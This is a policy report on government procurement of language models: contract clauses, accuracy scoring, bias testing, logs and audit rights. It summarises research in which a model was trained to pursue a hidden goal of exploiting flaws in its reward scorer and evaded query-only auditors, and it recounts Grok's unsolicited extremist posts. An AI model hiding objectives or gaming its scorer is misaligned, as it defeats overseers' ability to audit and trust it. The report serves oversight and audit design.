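| GSA clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" | Prioritise accuracy | Must acknowledge it | No direct duty |

The final wording could cause trouble because it drops the word "truthful" from the main duty, so a false answer is not in itself a breach. An agency would have to show that the supplier's work on the product was unreasonable, and an ordinary contracting officer is poorly placed to judge engineering practice. Evans and colleagues would have the evaluator examine the statement and ask whether the system could have recognised the problem, which is easier to establish from outside.

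The second detail is that the requirement to acknowledge uncertainty has its own "must". The sentence lists things that need only reasonable efforts, then continues "and must acknowledge uncertainty", so an agency could argue that this last duty is absolute. A supplier would reply that "reasonable efforts" applies to the whole sentence. GSA probably intended the supplier's reading, but an agency that cares about uncertainty should state in its own order which reading applies.

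### What remains of the neutrality requirement

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of the principles (Will, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, 2026). She thought the changes showed how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement was, but noted that GSA's options were limited because the executive order still binds it.

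A contractor must still provide, on request, documentation and testing methods relating to the "unbiased AI principles", although the clause no longer sets those principles out. This may satisfy M-26-04, which requires contract terms "addressing compliance" with the principles and explains those terms mainly as a set of documents to request. Suppliers must also report, within seven days, any material change that significantly increases bias or makes outputs less truthful.

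The government also keeps the right to run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but told Will that nobody can be sure what "unsolicited ideological content" means. McSherry worried that officials could use it to label something ideological and then refuse to work with the supplier.

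Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had also opposed the earlier drafts, was less worried. Anex-Ries expected the pared-back version to do much less harm, but saw some room for an official "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor". That seems fair. The supplier no longer promises neutrality, so a bad result on a test for ideological content does not obviously put it in breach. But the government can suspend use of the LLM "at any time", so a supplier that wants to keep the business will take the result seriously whatever the contract requires.

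### Paying for admitted uncertainty

An agency can make the uncertainty requirement testable by changing how it scores answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention, such as "I can't find a reliable answer to that", earns 0. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold that the agency picks. If the system's chance of being right on some question is p, answering it is worth more than abstaining when:

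p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t

p > t

So the system gains by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. With t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. Now compare two systems on the same 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Plain accuracy | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 80 − 60 = 20 |
| System B | 66 | 4 | 30 | 66% | 66 − 12 = 54 |

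A buyer who ranks bids by plain accuracy will choose A. B gives up 14 right answers to avoid 16 wrong ones, and that is a good exchange for any agency that thinks a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right one does good. (The two systems tie when a wrong answer costs 14/16 of a point, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.47.)

The agency can choose t by deciding how bad a wrong answer is. If giving someone the wrong benefit deadline does nine times as much harm as giving the right one does good, the penalty should be 9 points and t should be 0.9. System A then scores −100 and system B scores 30.

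When a product abstains, a member of staff may have to take over the enquiry, so an agency can deduct points for abstentions too. If each abstention loses 0.2 points and a wrong answer still loses 3, the break-even confidence falls from 75% to 70%, and B's score falls from 54 to 48. The agency needs some deduction or a minimum answer rate in any case, because otherwise a product that declines every question could outscore a useful one.

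Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang (2025) proposed this scoring rule in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and their explanation of false answers shows why a buyer might want it. The explanation starts with initial training, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern. If a birthday appears only once in the training text, the model has very little to learn it from, but it can easily produce a plausible date. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in that text, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

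Later training could teach a model to abstain in these cases, but they argue that it often doesn't because the benchmarks developers compete on give no credit for abstaining. For example, guessing someone's birthday gives a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while admitting ignorance gives none. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined graded answers simply as right or wrong.

Figures that OpenAI published alongside the paper show how much the grading matters. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the company's older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Plain accuracy puts the older model ahead by two points. With a threshold of 0.75, it scores −201 per 100 questions against −56 for the newer one. (Both would have done better to stay silent,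 though SimpleQA's questions were chosen for being hard.)

Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how the main benchmarks score answers, because they think an extra hallucination test would change little while those benchmarks still reward guessing. When payment depends on an acceptance test, that test is a main benchmark for the supplier, so a government buyer can apply their advice to it without waiting for the rest of the field.

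The agency should tell bidders the threshold in advance and include it in the model's instructions. Otherwise, the results will depend partly on whether the system happens to be as cautious as the buyer wants. Graders also need a rule for hedged answers. If "the deadline is probably 31 March" counts as an abstention whenever it turns out to be wrong, suppliers will have an incentive to make their systems hedge every answer.

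This scoring rule fills a gap in the legal texts, which require an LLM to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. That condition concerns the state of the evidence, but in many hallucinations the evidence is good and the model lacks it. Anyone could have looked up whether West Ham had played Maccabi Tel Aviv, so a supplier could argue that the GSA clause never required Copilot to express doubt. The scoring rule penalises a confident wrong answer whether the problem is in the evidence or in the model's knowledge of it.

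The test needs different reference answers for questions on which the evidence is incomplete. The correct answer to "How many people were homeless in this city last night?" may be that nobody counted, followed by the latest estimate and its date. A system that reports this should earn the full point, and one that gives only a number should lose three points.

A single threshold checks calibration at only one point. An agency that wants staff to be able to rely on stated confidence levels should ask the system for a percentage with each answer, then check how often the answers at each percentage are right. About 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be right. This takes many more graded questions, since each confidence level needs its own sample.

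### Measuring political even-handedness

M-26-04 mentions testing for political bias with pairs of prompts on political topics, as part of the extra information that agencies may request from vendors. The tester writes two requests that differ only in their political direction, such as "explain why the Democratic approach to healthcare is better" and the same sentence about the Republican approach. Graders compare the two answers. The model is not even-handed if it writes three warm paragraphs for one side and a short, heavily qualified one for the other.

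Anthropic published the largest developer test of this kind, *Measuring political bias in Claude*, in November 2025. A Claude model graded answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, checking whether the two answers in each pair engaged equally with their prompts, whether each acknowledged the opposing view, and whether the tested model refused to answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

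OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, from October 2025, instead used about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics with five phrasings each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model then graded the answers for five faults, such as stating a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and that strongly worded liberal prompts reduced its models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. Most people ask ChatGPT about other things, so that figure is weak evidence of how it handles political questions.

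Both companies did well on tests they had designed themselves, and both used AI graders. Anthropic checked its grader against two other models, which agreed with it on over 90% of individual cases, while human graders agreed with one another 85% of the time. The higher agreement among the AI graders does not show that they are fair, because the models were trained on similar text.

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) showed about 10,000 Americans answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the slant respondents saw. That is encouraging for a buyer, because such an instruction costs almost nothing and doesn't require changing the underlying model. But perceived slant reflects readers'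 opinions, and readers may call an accurate answer slanted if they dislike it.

A more basic problem is that paired prompts reward a model for treating both sides equally, but the evidence often favors one side. Given the prompts "explain why vaccines cause autism" and "explain why vaccines do not cause autism", a model that argued both equally well would get full marks for even-handedness but mislead users who sent the first. Testers avoid this by using topics on which reasonable people disagree about values, but whoever chooses them must first decide which disputes are political and which are factual.

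### A contested historical question

Suppose a federal museum buys an LLM to guide visitors, and one of them asks it whether the United States needed to drop atomic bombs on Japan. The question contains several smaller ones, and the four demands apply to them differently.

The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August, and the Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August. These dates are settled, so the guide should state them correctly and without hedging. The number of deaths is uncertain. Estimates for Hiroshima alone range from about 70,000 to 140,000 by the end of 1945, and a guide that gives a single figure without the range fails to acknowledge that the information is incomplete.

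Historians disagree about why Japan surrendered. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa has argued that Soviet entry into the war was decisive, while Richard Frank gives much more weight to the atomic bombs. The guide should report the disagreement and the main evidence on each side. Whether the bombing was justified depends on moral judgment as well as history, so neutrality matters most on this question, and paired prompts would be a sensible way to test for it.

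The principles work rather well for this case, as long as the grader splits up the question first. A grader who applied neutrality to the whole answer might mark the guide down for stating the dates too firmly, or accept a guide that treated the moral question as settled.

The cause of the American Civil War is a harder test. Americans still argue about it in political terms, but historians overwhelmingly agree that slavery was central, and South Carolina complained at length about Northern hostility to slavery in its declaration of secession. An answer that gave equal weight to states' rights and slavery would seem neutral but be misleading. Under the June draft of the GSA clause, a supplier could have faced a complaint under the truthfulness paragraph for giving the balanced answer, or under the neutrality paragraph for giving the accurate one. The final text resolves this conflict in favour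 of accuracy, which is probably its biggest improvement.

### The complaints about Grok

The most serious attempt to use the principles against a supplier concerned Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the system prompt. In July it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", which xAI attributed to an update that had made the bot imitate extremist posts by X users.

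In August 2025 the consumer group Public Citizen and more than 30 other organisations asked OMB to bar Grok from federal use, arguing that it was incompatible with the order's truth-seeking and neutrality requirements. They wrote again in October and in February 2026, when they also asked OMB to disclose whether anyone had evaluated Grok against the order.

Agencies mostly went ahead with buying Grok. The Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million within a week of Grok's Hitler posts. Wired reported in August 2025 that the General Services Administration (GSA) dropped xAI from a planned set of government-wide deals after the posts, then reversed course on instructions from the White House. On 25 September, GSA announced an agreement offering Grok to every federal agency for 42 cents each over 18 months. The Defense Department said in December that it would add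 Grok to its own AI platform.

The complaint appeared strong because the South Africa posts were false or misleading and nobody had asked for them. It would be hard to find a better example of unsolicited ideological content. However, the complaint has three legal difficulties.

The first difficulty is that the order prohibits developers only from intentionally encoding partisan judgments, and xAI said that one change was unauthorised and the other was a mistake. Second, the order exempts judgments that are readily accessible to the user, and xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the May episode. A partisan instruction in a published prompt might therefore be allowed if users could easily find it. Third, the posts came from the bot on X, and agencies buy a different configuration of the product.

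This last point also limits the developer tests. Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's paired prompts four months after the July posts, and both results may well be accurate. The posts came from a particular set of instructions on a particular platform, and a test of the general model would not have reproduced those conditions. An agency therefore needs results from the version its staff will use. GSA's March draft gave the government a right to test the system "as deployed and configured for government users". Passing a single test is not enough either, because the change that caused the July episode was live for less than a day and a test at another time could have missed it.

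To apply the principles fairly, OMB or GSA would have had to run such a test on Grok and publish the result, whether or not it supported the complaint. The reversal that Wired described suggests that the decision was based on politics. If so, the rule has the weakness that its critics feared. Its standard is so vague that officials can enforce it against suppliers they dislike and just as easily ignore it for suppliers they like, a risk the critics did not emphasise.

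### Free speech and the state as buyer

Government Executive's *White House instructs agencies to stop using ‘biased’ AI* reported that some experts thought M-26-04 could harm free speech. They worried that a government that decides what counts as true or neutral in its suppliers' products may influence what everyone else reads, because developers sell much the same model to the public. Evans and colleagues, who want truthfulness standards, worried most that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship and propaganda.

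Official information can change for political reasons, which is a practical danger when agencies use it to judge AI answers. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to state that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based, contradicting a large body of research. An agency that used the website as its reference would then have marked the scientifically accurate answer as wrong. Official guidance is a much riskier reference for scientific and historical questions than for benefit rules, which the government itself makes.

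The US Constitution limits the conditions the government can set when it buys AI, but less than it limits direct regulation. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on social media moderation, the Supreme Court wrote that it is not the government's job to decide "the right balance of private expression". A law requiring every chatbot to be politically neutral would face that objection.

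The order relies on the difference between regulating and buying. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes its statement that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate how privately sold AI models work but is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. This argument has considerable merit. An agency that orders a textbook can specify its contents, and nobody thinks the publisher's rights are at stake. The Supreme Court accepted a version of the argument in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), which let the government forbid abortion counselling within a health programme that it funded. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), it also tolerated vague criteria, such as "decency", for government arts grants.

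But the government's freedom to set terms as a buyer covers only what it is buying. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down a rule that groups receiving funds to fight AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule governed what those groups said on their own time and with their own money. Under *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), officials also generally may not end a contract to punish a contractor for criticising them.

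For LLMs, these cases suggest a line between the configuration the government receives and the model everyone uses. A requirement that the government's version answer factual questions accurately, admit uncertainty and offer no unsolicited political opinions looks like an ordinary specification. A requirement governing how the developer selects training data is harder to defend, because the same training shapes the product sold to the public. The June draft of the GSA clause crossed that line by naming training data selection. The final text still uses the word "train", but applies it to accuracy and objectivity rather than to any political view, which makes a successful challenge less likely.

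Trump's remarks at the signing would help a challenger. Axios quoted him as encouraging "all American companies to join us in rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", which suggests an aim well beyond the government's own purchases. But encouragement is not a contract condition, and a court would look mainly at the order's text. It would also have to decide whether a model's output is the developer's speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at an early stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

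Agencies can reduce the risk of abuse without waiting for the courts. They can define the neutrality requirement as behaviour a grader can observe, such as giving no opinion on a disputed question of values unless the user asks for one. They can also publish the topics, reference sources and grading instructions before the test, while keeping the questions sealed. By contrast, the March draft of the GSA clause did not require the government to disclose how it had tested a product for ideological content.

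## Auditability through documents, logs and testing rights

An agency can check an AI system only if the contract provides the necessary information or access. The agency can ask for the developer's documents, logs that the system keeps during use, and access to run its own tests.

The developer can document how it built the system, which tests it ran and which weaknesses it knows about, but the buyer has to take most of this on trust. Logs show what the system did in a particular case, though someone still has to compare its answer with a reliable source to check whether it was right. A test measures how often the system gets the buyer's questions wrong on the day of the test, but doesn't show the answers the system gave earlier.

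Auditability differs from both transparency and explainability. Transparency means that a developer or an agency discloses information about a system. A product can be fairly transparent but hard to audit if the company publishes pages of test scores that nobody outside can reproduce. Explainability is the degree to which someone can give the true reasons for a particular output. A buyer can audit a system without being able to explain it, as when Supply Ontario's evaluators could see that an AI scribe had changed the name of a drug but didn't know why.

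### Documents the developer wrote

OMB memo M-26-04 lists the minimum documents agencies must request in every solicitation for an LLM. It also has an enhanced list for uses where an agency decides it needs more.

| List | Item | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Acceptable use policy | Uses the developer permits and forbids |
| Minimum | Model, system or data card | Summary of training, known risks, benchmark scores |
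| Minimum | User resources | Tutorials and developer guides |
| Minimum | Feedback channel | A way to report outputs that violate the unbiased AI principles |
| Enhanced | Training and set-up | Work on factual accuracy, system prompts, content filters, adversarial testing, any training done abroad, changes made to satisfy other governments' rules |
| Enhanced | Evaluations | Bias tests and their methods; honesty and accuracy scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions |
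| Enhanced | Controls for the buyer | Custom instructions, tools for comparing models, features that show sources |
| Enhanced | Changes by other vendors | Prompts, filters or fine-tuning added by a vendor that did not develop the model |

The big developers already publish nearly everything on the minimum list, so asking for it adds little work for them and probably changes little. A benefits agency can't learn from anything on that list how often the model gets benefit questions wrong. The enhanced list is more useful, mainly because it includes system prompts and other vendors' changes, which shape the product that staff will use. Vought suggests that agencies may need it for public-facing LLMs. An agency can also score bidders on these disclosures if it states this in the solicitation.

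An earlier OMB memo, M-25-22, covers the rest of the contract's life. It directs agencies to include terms on data ownership, privacy, protection against lock-in, and continued testing and monitoring, and to have suppliers notify them before adding new AI features. Under M-26-04, agencies should also consider requiring updated disclosures whenever a supplier adds an AI component to the LLM. This is a weak provision because it leaves the updates optional when the old documents no longer describe the product.

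In drafts of its clause, GSA asked for more revealing material, including the system's decision-making logic, known biases, "truthfulness concerns" and performance metrics. But it asked only for "existing commercial documentation", so a supplier that had never measured its product's accuracy would have had no report to hand over.

Article 11 of the EU's AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to prepare technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date, so that regulators can assess whether the system complies. The buyer does not automatically receive this documentation. Under Article 13, the buyer receives less detailed instructions for use, which cover the system's intended purpose, expected accuracy, known risks and how to interpret its outputs and logs. These duties apply from the same dates as the Act's accuracy requirement.

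The EU model clauses close this gap by contract. On delivery, the supplier must hand over technical documentation that is good enough for the buyer or a third party to assess compliance. Unlike the accuracy annex, which is blank, the European Commission's annex on documentation lists, among other things, the system's version, any third-party models inside it and how the supplier modified them, the origin of the training data, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. A signed report is still the supplier's own account, but it identifies someone who can be asked about it.

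### Records the system keeps

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor how the system operates. This does not require a log of every question and answer. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it.

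Under the Act, suppliers and deployers (the organisations that use a system, such as agencies) must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't cover British police, but six months would have been long enough in the West Midlands case, where the force took about three months to trace the invented match to Copilot. Six months may be too short if someone appeals against a benefit refusal a year later. An agency should keep its logs for at least as long as people can challenge its decisions.

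The EU model clauses go further than the Act. They require the supplier to keep the logs for the whole contract and give them to the buyer at the end, and an optional term gives the buyer real-time access. Agencies should take the option, because otherwise they may not learn that the logs omit something important until they need it.

In the United States, the GSA clause requires the supplier to permanently delete government data at the end of a contract, including copies and backups, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. GSA's March draft counted logs as government data. Deletion protects privacy, but an agency that does not export its logs first could lose the evidence of what the system told people.

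Ownership of the logs has also become less clear. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked GSA to let contractors keep telemetry, security logs and usage metrics. The final clause excludes "technical system-level generated information" from the outputs the government owns, according to Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A supplier could argue that this exclusion covers the log entry showing which model version answered a question. An agency can avoid this dispute if its order lists the fields it wants: the question, answer, time, model version, documents retrieved and user's account.

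### Summaries of intermediate steps

A chatbot that answers only from its training leaves little to log besides the question and the answer. An AI agent may search several databases, pass part of the task to another model and discard some of what it finds, and an error at any of these steps can spoil the result. GSA's March draft therefore required AI systems to summarise their intermediate steps. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes how the final clause kept a weaker version of this idea.

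| | March 2026 draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Summary of processing actions and decision points | Summary of the intermediate actions the system recorded |
| Choice of model | Routing decisions and the rationale for them | Routing decisions |
| Sources | Full attribution, with links and excerpts | Retrieval sources |
| Human access | Separate duty to log it and show it to the government | Included in the summary |
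| Limits | None stated | Only functions the system performs and records |
| If the capability is missing | No exception | Best-effort development and an interim substitute |

The limit to what the system "records" is the most worrying change. On a reading that favours the supplier, one whose product has poor logging owes the government only a poor summary. The duty to develop missing capabilities partly offsets this, but it requires only best efforts. Zava advises buyers to retrieve one summary during the pilot and see what is missing, which costs almost nothing and is much easier than arguing about the wording afterwards.

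The final clause also states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". This important caveat reflects research on chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce while working towards an answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) collected evidence that this text is often not a record of how the model decided, though a reader may take it for one. In one experiment, changing the order of multiple-choice options led models to choose different answers in up to 36% of cases, and their written reasoning never mentioned the order. In others, models made a mistake in the written steps and still reached the correct answer, so something other than those steps must have produced it.

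In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, partly defends the use of models' written reasoning as evidence. It describes this reasoning as a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan, and argues that most safety analyses do not need it to be a complete account. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' explanations of their own answers help an observer predict what the model will do in related cases, and found that they do. If a model's explanation for rejecting a claim is that the applicant's income was too high, an auditor can rerun the case with a lower income and see whether the answer changes.

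Buyers can use a model's written reasoning to decide what to test, but it is a poor substitute for testing. Records of actions are more reliable. If the log shows that an assistant retrieved last year's benefit rates, the retrieval happened, regardless of what the model wrote about it.

A more ambitious optional term in the EU model clauses requires the supplier to help the buyer explain individual decisions to the people affected, and to provide whatever information is needed to show how the system produced a particular output, including source code and training data. This may work for a scoring formula with a dozen inputs, but the supplier of an LLM could hand over all of this and still be unable to explain one answer. The buyer can more realistically tell the person affected which documents the system used, what it produced and which official made the decision.

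### The right to run tests

The GSA clause gives the government the right to run automated tests on the LLM as deployed and configured for government users. The March draft required the contractor to provide tools for this. The final clause requires only best efforts, so an agency should try running tests before it accepts the product.

The government can keep its benchmarks secret to some extent. Under the June draft, it could test without warning and had to reveal its benchmarks only if it relied on a finding of biased AI to take action against the contractor, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. That compromise is reasonable, since a supplier cannot rebut a test it has never seen. Secrecy is also limited in practice, because an automated test sends its questions to the supplier's servers, where the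 supplier could record them. Only the reference answers and the grading stay hidden. GSA's March draft addressed this legally by treating benchmarks as government data, which suppliers may not use for training.

The EU model clauses give the buyer a broader right, but one it can use less often. The buyer, or an independent auditor, can demand information, interview the supplier's staff and visit its premises. The buyer can publish the conclusions and set a deadline for fixing problems, and a supplier that misses it is in default. The buyer always pays the auditor. It also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs, unless the audit finds that the supplier failed to meet its obligations. The buyer can audit only once per calendar year or after a "substantial modification", while an automated benchmark can run every week.

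### A model replaced under the same name

Vendors do change products without renaming them. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions about whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. An early version of the paper, which tested only prime numbers, had reported a fall from about 98% to 2%. Critics pointed out that a model could get a perfect score on that test by calling every number prime, so the researchers added composite numbers. The models are long obsolete, but a buyer who repeats a test on a changed product can make the same mistake of using only questions that have the same correct answer.

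Suppose the benefits assistant, which answers 200,000 enquiries a year, or about 548 a day, passed its acceptance test and has a true error rate of 2%. The supplier runs another company's model under its own product name. On 1 March the supplier switches to a cheaper model, and the error rate on benefit questions rises to 5%. The assistant now gives about 27 wrong answers a day instead of 11, and nobody using it can see that anything has changed.

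The agency has the best chance of catching the drop before the switch. The GSA clause requires the supplier to make reasonable efforts to give the government access to a successor model alongside the old one for at least 30 days, or 15 days for a minor version. If access opens on 30 January, the agency can run its test in February and find the 5% error rate before it affects any claimant. The test has to run the successor with the assistant's own instructions and documents. If the supplier calls the change a minor version, it can wait until 14 February to open access.

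The contractor might not control when a model is retired. If another company retires it, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days of hearing about it, and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. In a current example from Zava, Anthropic notified developers on 30 September 2026 that one of its Claude models would retire on 30 November. A contractor that told its agency on the deadline, 7 October, would have given it 54 days' notice.

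If the supplier does not disclose the change, a log that records the model version will still show a new version on 1 March. An agency that monitors this field will learn that day that the model has changed, but not that the new one is worse. If the developer changes the model without changing the version label, the log will not show the change.

The clause also requires the contractor to give notice within seven days of identifying a change that makes the product worse. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and the negative effects found. If the contractor tests a new model on 20 March and finds it worse, the notice is due by 27 March. A contractor that never tests the model may have nothing to report, so the term creates some incentive not to test. An agency can remove that incentive by requiring the contractor to test every new model before release.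 It can also copy a term from GSA's March draft, which required 30 days' written notice before any planned change to the AI systems the contractor had disclosed.

The agency's own benchmark does not depend on the supplier's honesty or diligence. Its next run will show the drop if the test is large enough to distinguish 2% from 5%.

| Right | What the agency learns | When | Extra wrong answers by then |
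|---|---|---|---|
| Successor access | The new model's error rate | February | None |
| Log of model versions | A different model is answering | 1 March | None yet, but 16 a day until someone tests it |
| Seven-day notice | The supplier's account of the drop | 27 March, if the supplier tested on 20 March | About 430 |
| Monthly benchmark | The drop, on the agency's questions | 1 April | About 510 |
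| Quarterly benchmark | The drop, on the agency's questions | 1 June | About 1,510 |
| New model card | General scores, which may have risen | Whenever the supplier sends it | Does not reveal the drop |

Once the agency knows about the drop, access to the logs becomes the most useful of these rights. If the monthly benchmark finds the problem on 1 April, the agency can use the version field to identify the roughly 17,000 answers the new model has given since 1 March, then search those conversations for claimants who need a correction.

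Agencies can also check whether the model has been switched, and they don't need to grade any answers to do so. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used statistical tests to compare answers from 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. Eleven of the services produced a different pattern of answers. An agency using a closed model has no published weights to compare with, but it can save a large set of answers on the day of acceptance and compare new ones with them each week. A difference does not prove that accuracy fell, but it is a reason to pay for a full test.

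Under the EU model clauses, the same switch may not count as a substantial modification. A change counts only if the supplier's original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A buyer who has already used that year's audit might therefore have to show, without an audit, that accuracy fell below the contract's level before getting another one. A supplier could also list future model updates as planned changes so that they would not count. The buyer can fix both problems by stating in the contract that any replacement of the underlying model is a substantial modification.

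### Trade secrets, security and resellers

Suppliers object that documents about a model's logic, training and testing contain trade secrets, and governments have largely accepted this objection. M-26-04 advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that GSA's June draft excluded trade secrets from its documentation duties. In most purchases, agencies lose little by this concession, because they can count a model's wrong answers without seeing its code. If a supplier refuses both disclosure and testing, however, the agency has to rely on the supplier's word. A supplier that wants to keep its methods secret therefore has good reason to accept generous testing rights.

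The security objection is that sensitive material is more likely to leak when more people can see it. A rival or hostile state that stole the weights could run the model. Logs are a risk too, because they collect everything that officials and claimants have typed into the system. Shorter or less detailed logs would reduce that risk but would also lose evidence that auditors need. GSA's March draft took a better approach, limiting human review of government data to what is strictly necessary and requiring a visible record of each access. Outside experts who need to examine a model's internals can work on the developer's premises or through a restricted interface, so that the weights stay with the developer.

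Resellers and integrators raise an objection that is harder to answer. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA that these firms have no access to a model's architecture, training data or internal tests, so they cannot document them. It added that the major developers sell on standard, non-negotiable terms and do not write attestations for individual contracts. It wanted contractors to be allowed to use published material instead, such as security certificates and packages from FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services.

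This would be adequate evidence of security but no evidence of accuracy, because a secure assistant can still give people the wrong deadline. The final clause lets contractors show compliance through attestations, documented due diligence and terms passed down to subcontractors, and requires best efforts in choosing and overseeing subcontractors. If a developer refuses a contractor's request for information, the contractor will presumably document the refusal, leaving the agency with a record of the contractor's due diligence but no more information about the model.

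The association also made a better proposal, in which GSA would negotiate terms directly with the leading developers and publish a list of approved developers for contractors to use. One negotiation could then replace hundreds of hopeless requests from small resellers. Testing rights also help, because an agency needs only the finished product to run a benchmark, however many companies stand between the agency and the developer.

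### What auditors can find without internal access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that querying a system and reading its outputs is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors who can also see the model's weights and internal activity can search more efficiently for inputs that make it fail, and can retrain it slightly to see whether it has abilities it does not normally show. Documents about training and deployment help them decide where to look and trace a fault to its cause.

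In an experiment at Anthropic, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This suggests that some defects are very hard to find from outside, although four teams are a small sample and the experiment doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data.

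How much internal access to a model matters to a public buyer depends on what the buyer wants to know. An agency with a good random sample of outputs can measure the error rate on a defined task as well as the developer can, and internal access would not make the estimate more accurate. Internal access matters more for rare failures and behaviours that appear only in unusual conditions, because a random sample may never include them. A benefits agency can probably manage with queries, logs and a decent set of documents. An agency that wants an AI agent to move money or run part of a power grid should also want experts to examine the inside of the model. Few agencies could do this themselves, so it would be sensible to give that access to a shared government evaluator.

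### Peer review in Canada and public records in Britain

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. An agency first completes an impact assessment, which assigns the system to one of four levels. From the second level up, the agency must obtain a peer review and publish at least a plain-language summary of it before launch. The reviewers can be experts from government, a university, a non-governmental organisation or a specialist company. This lets someone other than the developer examine the evidence before the system is used, although an agency that picks and pays its own reviewer may avoid the strictest ones.

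The directive also requires the government to retain the right to access and test proprietary components of purchased software when needed for an audit, investigation or court case, and to authorise outside parties to do so. This right covers every released version, so a supplier could not block an investigation by saying it has since replaced the product.

Evidence of compliance is less encouraging. In 2024 researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University in Ontario compiled a register of about 300 automated tools in the Canadian federal government, when agencies had published fewer than 20 impact assessments. The gap overstates the number of violations, because many of those tools played no part in administrative decisions and would not have needed an assessment. But outsiders could not tell which agencies were exempt and which had ignored the rule.

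In February 2024, the British government made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for central government departments. They must publish a record for tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact with people directly. Each record covers what the tool does, why the department uses it, who supplied it, what data it relies on and how staff oversee it. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that departments and other bodies had published only 33 records by January 2025.

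Even a complete set of British records would provide transparency more than auditability, because readers learn that a tool exists but get no logs and no right to test it. The requirement to publish them does not cover police forces, so West Midlands Police had no duty to publish anything about Copilot. Journalists, MPs and claimants can use the records to work out which questions to ask, and that can lead to an audit. Canada's directive gives the government better access to the system itself, but the public can judge how agencies use it only from the reviews those agencies publish.

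## Provenance of answers, content and systems

Procurement rules use the word provenance for three different records, and a buyer can have one without the others. Answer provenance records which sources an answer is based on. Content provenance records whether AI made a text, image or recording. System provenance records where a model and its training data came from.

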